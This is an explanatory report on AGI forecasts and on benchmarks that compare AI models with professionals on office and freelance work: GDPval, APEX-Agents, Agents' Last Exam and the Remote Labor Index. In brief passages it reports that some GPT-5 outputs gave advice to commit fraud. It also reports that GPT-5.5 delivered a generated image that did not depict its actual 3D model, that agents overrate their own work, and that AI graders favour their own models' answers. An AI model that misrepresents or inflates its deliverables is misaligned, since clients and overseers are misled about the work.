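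The medians also hide very wide uncertainty. In 2023 the researchers put a 10% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance on all occupations becoming automatable by 2037. The chance reached 50% only in 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, 20 and 79 years later. The published medians also depend on how analysts combine thousands of individual guesses. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report in which Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 answers, and he released his code so that others could try different methods. For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives a date of 2059, while other accounts give 2060.

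The latest edition of the AI Impacts survey was published in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered it. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them. It thinks staff of the frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there. These researchers see the newest models first, so their underrepresentation may make the forecast dates later, though they also have a commercial interest in rapid progress.

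Both of AI Impacts' definitions cover physical work, so machines would have to outperform surgeons and plumbers as well as editors. Machines must also be cheaper than people. In these respects high-level machine intelligence is much harder to achieve than AGI as LEAP defines it, although its human standard is lower than LEAP's 90th percentile. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence at 2042, while LEAP's experts, answering more than a year later and after further progress, put AGI at 2050 even assuming it happens this century. The two groups were different people, and LEAP's panelists had to allow for a slow vote. Even so, forecasters reasoning carefully from the definitions would probably not have put the apparently harder target first. Long, precise definitions make forecasts easier to interpret, but respondents may not take every clause into account.

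### Metaculus and the looser definitions

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who registers, resolves its question on "weakly general AI" by a list of concrete achievements rather than a vote. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind once used in a chatbot contest, score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and do as well as the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, from less than 100 hours of play.

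The question on the "first general AI system" sets requirements that are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and audio. It must average 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

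According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI forecasts, the date Metaculus forecasters predict for general AI has moved earlier as AI has improved. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weaker of two systems (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stronger (about 1,900).

The achievements are much easier to check than LEAP's definition, but none of them is a job. A system could pass all four parts of either question and still be unable to close a company's accounts, because no part requires it to work for weeks on the same messy files or to learn an employer's procedures. Conversely, an AI might do the work of most accountants, paralegals and programmers but fail the harder question because it couldn't put a model car together, or because its developer had trained it never to pose as a human. A set of specialist programs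 could together do most office work and still not qualify, because Metaculus requires a single system.

When AGI is defined more vaguely, some researchers say it already exists. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 AI researchers online, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that such AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. LEAP's definition is stricter, with "every occupation" in place of "a wide range" of tasks and the 90th percentile in place of "a well-trained human".

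The wording can't explain all of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while large expert surveys have given later dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in late 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed likely in 2027. These forecasters differ in their methods and views of AI as well as their definitions, so the AI Impacts surveys remain the best evidence for the effect of wording alone.

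### How the forecasts have held up

Some of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of them with events. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He had argued that spring that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which gave him a reason to emphasize fast progress, but he also scored his own forecasts, and several were too slow. His forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most panelists'.

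| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

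In Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic; what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute drew a similar conclusion about its own panel in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), saying that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

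Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds only another two points for the next step will be far too low.

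The forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though Todd cautions that full validation could take several years.

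The forecasters did better on the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, did not expect large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that there have been none. In an early wave, LEAP's median expert predicted that US white-collar employment would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

So the record supports moving the AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The clearest misses were on tests with fixed answers, where AI has improved fastest, while LEAP's definition of AGI depends at least as much on occupations whose work is hard to test. The misses are also not independent, because they all come from the same 18 months of unusually fast progress. If progress slows, the same panelists could overestimate it on the next set of questions.

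AI Impacts' surveys allow a check over a longer period. Their date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060, then 2047, then 2042. If forecasters properly account for what they know, their dates should move later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, particularly since the respondents changed each time, but they fit the pattern in LEAP's short-term results.

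LEAP's panelists have started to raise their forecasts of AI's impact. In the first and eighth waves, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress the most, moved about twice as far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10 and dealt with major harms. The institute chose the benefits of AI as the subject of the next wave, so the panel's median of 2050 still dates from four months before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes.

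## GDPval and the office-work tests that followed it

When LEAP's panelists vote on whether AI outperforms professionals, they won't have a test that compares the two in every occupation. OpenAI released a partial one, GDPval (named after gross domestic product), in September 2025. AI models do office tasks that experienced professionals have already done, and other professionals judge whose work is better. At launch, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Seven months later, the best model did so in 85%.

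### How OpenAI chose the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). It includes the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail, which supplied only four, for a total of 44. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each O*NET task as digital or not. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

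Under the 60% rule, GDPval includes registered nurses, recreation workers and police supervisors, whom few people would call office workers. It tests only the desk work in these jobs.

GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so an occupation's size doesn't affect its weight in the score. Concierges count as much as general and operations managers, even though concierges in the United States earn about $1.8 billion a year in total and the managers earn $477 billion, or 265 times as much.

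Professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable (the finished document, spreadsheet, drawing or video). The writer's deliverable serves as the human baseline. A general reviewer checked each task, someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do it with the files supplied, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Tasks went through five human reviews on average.

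The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the launch scores come from these. The task writers estimated that the public tasks took an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours). Reviewers checked the estimates, but a separate table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same tasks, so the figure is rough. The public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 (about 14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

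### From the brief to the score

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* includes a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. People buying or building a home there can stay on the property in the meantime, and the concierge team handles their reservations. The task is to make a PDF that takes staff through a reservation step by step, with screenshots. It must be easy to follow, look professionally branded and work in print and on screen. The task comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

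An AI model has to turn these notes and pictures into a clear manual. It doesn't have to find out how the reservation system works, take the screenshots or ask a colleague where new staff make mistakes.

A grader from the same occupation then sees the brief, the source files and both PDFs, without being told who made which. The grader ranks the PDFs and explains the ranking in writing. At launch, each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

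The poster does not give a verdict for the concierge task, but suppose graders prefer the AI's work in three of the nine comparisons, prefer the concierge's in five and call one a tie. The AI's win rate on this task is three ninths, or 33%. Its win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate its work at least as good as the professional's, is four ninths, or 44%. The model's score is the average over all the tasks.

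The graders may sometimes have guessed which document came from an AI. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders could have marked these documents down because they dislike AI writing, or up because they expect AI to be good.

### Scores since launch

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored highest when GDPval launched, which is some reassurance that OpenAI had not designed the test to favor its own models. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an Epoch AI review of three such tests. The April figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

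| Date | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Patwardhan and colleagues first described 47.6% as just over half of the tasks, then corrected this to just under half in a later version of *GDPval*. The performance tables in two newer OpenAI announcements, *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September), do not include the official GDPval score.

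Counting ties with wins makes the scores look slightly better than they are. If an AI and a professional were equally good and graders called 20% of comparisons a tie, each would win 40%, and the AI's win-or-tie rate would be 60%. Parity is therefore somewhat above 50%, depending on how often graders choose a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had clearly passed parity, scoring 74% with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, but with 50% wins and 21% ties. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default, so a model's score there can be much lower than in OpenAI's announcements.

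### What a score above 50% means

A model that scores well above 50% usually produces a document that people in the occupation consider at least as good as one by an experienced colleague. This is strong evidence about a large class of work, since the tasks include legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. The professionals who produced the human versions had years of experience and knew the tasks from their own jobs, so they probably set a higher standard than the average worker would have.

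The GDPval score doesn't show how many occupations AI could take over, because that depends on how AI's failures are spread across occupations. At launch, the strongest models came close to parity with human professionals in government, retail and wholesale, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

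The score also doesn't measure how bad the AI's failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, had lost to the professional. The experts judged about 29% of the losing deliverables unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most of the others were usable but weaker than the professional's. If the sample was typical, up to 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unusable and up to 2% were catastrophic. The experts did not rate the professionals' work on the same scale, so we can't tell how much worse this is than the human record. GPT-5.5 loses far fewer comparisons, but its score doesn't show whether its remaining errors are harmless.

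In 23% of these second ratings, the experts disagreed with the first rating and preferred GPT-5's version. So differences in taste probably explain some of the 15% of comparisons that GPT-5.5 lost, and a perfect score may be impossible.

Presentation seems to matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text deliverables and GPT-5 won 22%. Surprisingly for a language model, Claude did better on other formats, winning 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint slides. Graders may have rewarded Claude's layouts, its main strength, but the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.

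The launch scores also understated what the models could do. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting its work. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points. Work to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

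### Time and cost with a human reviewer

GPT-5 did the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times more cheaply, counting only computing. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says frontier models in general are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper, but that this leaves out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed and cost when an expert has to check the result.

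In the simplest scenario, the expert asks the AI once, reviews its work and redoes the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time a person needs for the task and w the model's win rate, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H. The review time is 109 minutes, the average time graders spent when they first assessed a task. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert alone would need 404 minutes, so using GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. The last column of the table is for an expert who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough.

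| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without review | Speed gain with one try | Speed gain with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would lose time, because she would spend nearly two hours reviewing work that she would then have to redo in seven of eight cases. At GPT-5's speed, trying the model once saves time only if its win rate is above 28%.

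The same formula gives a rough idea of how much time newer models could save. With GPT-5.5's 84.9%, counting ties as good enough and leaving the other times unchanged, the work goes about 2.3 times as fast. If the AI never failed but the expert still checked everything, it would go about 3.6 times as fast. Beyond that point, better work from the AI would save more time only if people also spent less time checking it.

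The calculation understates the savings from AI in some ways, because it leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a professional's work and assumes that the expert throws away a weaker draft instead of fixing it. But it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that gets past the reviewer. In medicine or law, one such mistake could cancel the savings from hundreds of good documents.

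### Automated grading and GDPval-AA

Human grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an AI model to imitate the graders. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even the human figure is low, since two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. The gap of about five points is therefore about a quarter of the human experts' margin over chance. The automated grader agreed with the experts less often when grading OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models favor their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

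The research company Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks to compare models' work with that of other models instead of professionals. Its test, GDPval-AA, gives every model the same scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. When Brand and Burnham described the test in February 2026, another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the work in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

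The second version of the scale was anchored with human professional work, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an entry in the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that it had re-anchored the scale. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges and fixes an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often they would prefer it to a professional's.

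GDPval-AA can still separate models that the official test no longer separates well. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by only two points on the official test. On version 2 of GDPval-AA, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, was rated 1748, compared with 1494 for GPT-5.5. By the same formula, judges would choose Sol's work over GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time, even though GPT-5.5 already matched or beat professionals in most comparisons.

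Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models would catch up with GDPval's human baseline. They argued that the test has no upper limit because increasingly strong models could replace the professionals as the baseline. GDPval-AA suggests that this works for tracking AI's progress on the tasks, but once a model is the baseline, scores no longer show how AI compares with the people who do the tasks for a living.

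### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on GDPval would not mean that AI could do digital jobs from end to end. Their main reason is that the tasks are self-contained. The model gets one brief with everything it needs, works alone and produces one result. Office workers usually have to ask what the client wants, find the right files among many, follow company policies and revise a draft after feedback.

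OpenAI acknowledges most of this. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. OpenAI points out that a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

The graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. This partly answers Brand and Burnham, since professionals often do get clear instructions. But writing those instructions is also knowledge work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

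Brand and Burnham also found that a few of the tasks are going out of date. More than half of the tasks rely on web research, and about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over. They also questioned whether graders judge the work as a paying customer would or by its appearance.

They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs before it replaces them. Professionals would have AI do more of the work and spend more of their own time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They base this prediction on how the tests are designed rather than on observations of AI in offices, so a model with a high GDPval score might also turn out to be good at messy work. Epoch AI has tried to find out by giving AI work that its own staff do.

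### APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, includes some of the irrelevant and disorganized files that GDPval leaves out. Its 480 tasks are all public and come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Its folder contains information about the breach and articles about the law, but also files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe. Other folders contain duplicates and half-finished projects.

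Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert about two hours. An AI model grades the answers against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. About nine in ten answers are plain text, so good layout can't earn much credit. The model being tested has no web access, so it has to find what it needs in the folder it is given.

In February 2026 the best score was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis had rated that model well above GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, so it would probably have scored more than 70% on the official GDPval. A model that could probably match professionals on most of GDPval's day-long tasks therefore failed most of these two-hour tasks. Task length is a poor guide to difficulty when the tests differ in other ways.

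Messy folders may explain part of the difference, but Mercor also used AI models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of work in the three professions. The rubric doesn't compare the AI with a person, so the 30% doesn't show how well the model does relative to practicing lawyers and bankers. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold keeps the model from showing its full ability, because the model has to choose among 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard software that models already know how to use.

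Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of APEX-Agents, which GPT-5.5 led in April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). Scores from that version are not directly comparable with the earlier 30% if the two use different scaffolds.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of work than APEX-Agents, with long-running professional workflows from 55 fields. It tests agents, which are AI models that work through many steps using tools such as a browser, files and a command line. The table shows the scores OpenAI published with its two most recent flagship models.

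| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 59.3% |

The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored eight points higher in September than in July. OpenAI's September table lists each model's best result across reasoning settings, while its July text refers to one setting for Fable 5, which may explain the rise. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by less than six points (OpenAI's July announcement gives Sol 53.6 in the text and 52.7% in the table), so the way a tester runs a model can affect its score more than a new generation of models does. Neither announcement reports how well human professionals do, so we can't tell from Astra's 59.3% whether it does better or worse than they do.

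Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen more slowly than scores on GDPval. The score rose by about 12 points between GPT-5.5, released in April, and Astra, released in September. GDPval's top score started from nearly the same level, 47.6%, and rose by 26 points in its first five months. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but it suggests that models will take longer to approach the ceiling of Agents' Last Exam.

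### How quickly a fixed test wears out

In September 2025, professionals still did better than the best model on GDPval. By April 2026, the best model lost only 15% of comparisons with them, so a benchmark that took thousands of hours of expert work to build was close to saturation in well under a year. By July, OpenAI's launch table listed GDPval-AA and Agents' Last Exam instead. But on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best score in February 2026 was still 4%.

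Better general ability probably explains much of the rise, since new models improved on many other tests over the same months. Training aimed at such tasks may explain some of it. OpenAI reported at launch that extra training had improved the GDPval performance of an experimental version of GPT-5. The briefs and reference files of the 220 tasks are also public, so developers may have trained later models on them. Training on realistic office tasks can make a model more useful at work, but it can also raise the score more than it improves the model's ability on other kinds of tasks.

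Replacing a test that has become too easy with a harder one gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The top figure fell from 84.9% on GDPval in April to 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam in July, even though the newer model was more capable. Only the GDPval figure compares a model with professionals. Since OpenAI stopped including GDPval in its announcements, the newest models have scored higher on harder tasks, but no human results have been published alongside their scores.

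## The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on whole freelance projects and compares each result with work a professional delivered. GPT-5.5, which matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval's comparisons, produced acceptable work on only 6% of the RLI's projects. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

Two American organizations built the Remote Labor Index: the Center for AI Safety, a think tank that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI. At launch, Scale AI said it had chosen freelance work because such work gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. Unlike most office jobs, a freelance project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product.

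### How 550 projects became 240

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, and dropped those that did not suit a standardized test. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs each, and bought samples of their past work for $15 to $200 apiece. This gave them 550 projects. They then removed projects that required contact with other people or used file formats they could not display, asked freelancers for missing material, and replaced real names and logos with invented ones. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. More than four in five came from Upwork, and most of the rest were digital works that the team found online and used with their creators' permission.

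The projects include a pair of Halloween advertisements, a browser game in which falling objects merge, and an interactive map of world happiness scores. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. A few very large projects, the longest of which took 450 hours, raise the average. Prices are similarly skewed, with a mean of $633 and a median of $200. The professionals reported these figures themselves, and times are missing for 16% of projects.

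The mean price divided by the mean time is about $22 an hour, so the RLI's human standard is probably closer to the ordinary people who now do this work than to LEAP's 90th-percentile professional.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work that needs a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions make the index easier than freelance work as a whole. The researchers also left out most writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little, but this makes the index harder. Because the exclusions have opposite effects, an automation rate of 40% could be either above or below the share of all remote freelance work that AI can do.

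The largest categories among the remaining projects include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture, and there is no category for accounting. Most of the projects are not typical office work, so the index is at best indirect evidence of how well AI can do the work of accountants and paralegals.

### Judging as a client would

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They read the brief, study the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. They rate it as worse than, as good as, or better than the freelancer's. They allow small flaws in the AI's version if the freelancer's work has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

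Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every project that an AI had passed. Two members also re-evaluated 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good AI work that evaluators had rejected. Because the sample was small, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%. Even that rate would matter for a low-scoring agent, since one that passed six projects could have had about 13 others wrongly rejected.

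A harder problem is that the index doesn't measure how often freelancers succeed. The team kept a project only if the freelancer's work was good enough for a client to accept, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. Real freelancers sometimes fail to follow the brief or deliver poor work. If a second freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators would surely reject some of the results, so AI could match the typical freelancer at a score well below 100%, though nobody has measured that score.

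### Four measures

The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. It does not rise when an agent's work improves but still falls short of that standard, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate an Elo score. Evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the one closer to meeting the brief, or the better one if both meet it. The human baseline is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. At launch, the agent Manus scored 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. Evaluators would therefore prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although Manus had completed only four more projects to the freelancer's standard.

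"Dollars earned" is the total that freelancers charged for the projects an agent completed. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That percentage is half its automation rate because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

The fourth measure is cost savings. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines it as the average percentage saved by using the agent across all projects, counting failed projects as zero. The original paper has a variant called "autoflation", which is how much the total price of the projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each.

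Both versions leave out what the buyer spends on the agent's failed attempts. Suppose freelancers charge $200 for each of ten projects, and an agent costs $50 per project but completes only one. The measured saving is 7.5%. But a buyer who tried the agent on all ten and then hired freelancers for the other nine would spend $2,300 instead of $2,000, before paying anyone to check the agent's work.

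### How the agents fail

Manus led at launch with six completed projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written reasons for roughly 400 judgments by kind of fault, and a piece of work could have more than one kind.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
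| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistency between files | 14.8% |

Agents sometimes failed in crude ways, such as delivering eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes or drawing houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. Many failures occurred because the agents could not check their work by looking at it, listening to it or playing it. Their successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and charts for the web.

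An apartment renovation shows why this is difficult. The client supplies a scanned floor plan in meters, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. The freelancer has to trace the plan into a clean scale drawing, design three versions of the bathroom with the toilet in a fixed position, and draw six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches. Each bathroom design needs at least three realistic images and the 3D model used to make them. The chosen layout also needs plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and the toilet's installation. All of these have to match, so one misplaced wall in the first drawing can make the rest wrong.

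According to the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture did not show the design that the client would have received. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AI systems in the update, but a client would still not have accepted its work.

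In another project, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. This is a much smaller fault than an empty file, and an evaluator needs more time and knowledge to find it.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The latest scores come from a leaderboard dated November 10, 2026, reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The last column of the table converts each rate into a number of projects.

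| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini Argon | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
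| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had results for the other 22. Fable 5 had passed 35 projects by then. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still a record at the time. Its later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes, so it apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

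Scale AI gives no margin of error for the automation rate. If the projects are a random sample of such work, the usual formula gives a margin of about five percentage points either way for a score near 16%, and six for a score near 41%. The one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is therefore too small to show which is better, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

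### Better models or a better setup?

The Center for AI Safety changed the way it ran the agents between early and mid-2026, so the table combines progress in the models with progress in how they were run. In the first runs, agents that used a computer's screen and mouse had one hour per session by default. Agents restricted to a command line had tools for generating images, speech and video. The spending limit was $30 per project, but the average cost was $2.34.

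In mid-2026, each model had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for tasks such as 3D design, video editing and music. It also had access to a powerful graphics processor when a project required one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more per word. A second agent, the critic, opened the files and reviewed them as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

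Changes like these can matter a great deal when scores are low. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked from a command line, but only two when it used the screen and mouse. The early scores probably understated what the models could do, especially since more time and a reviewer can fix faults like truncated videos and missing files.

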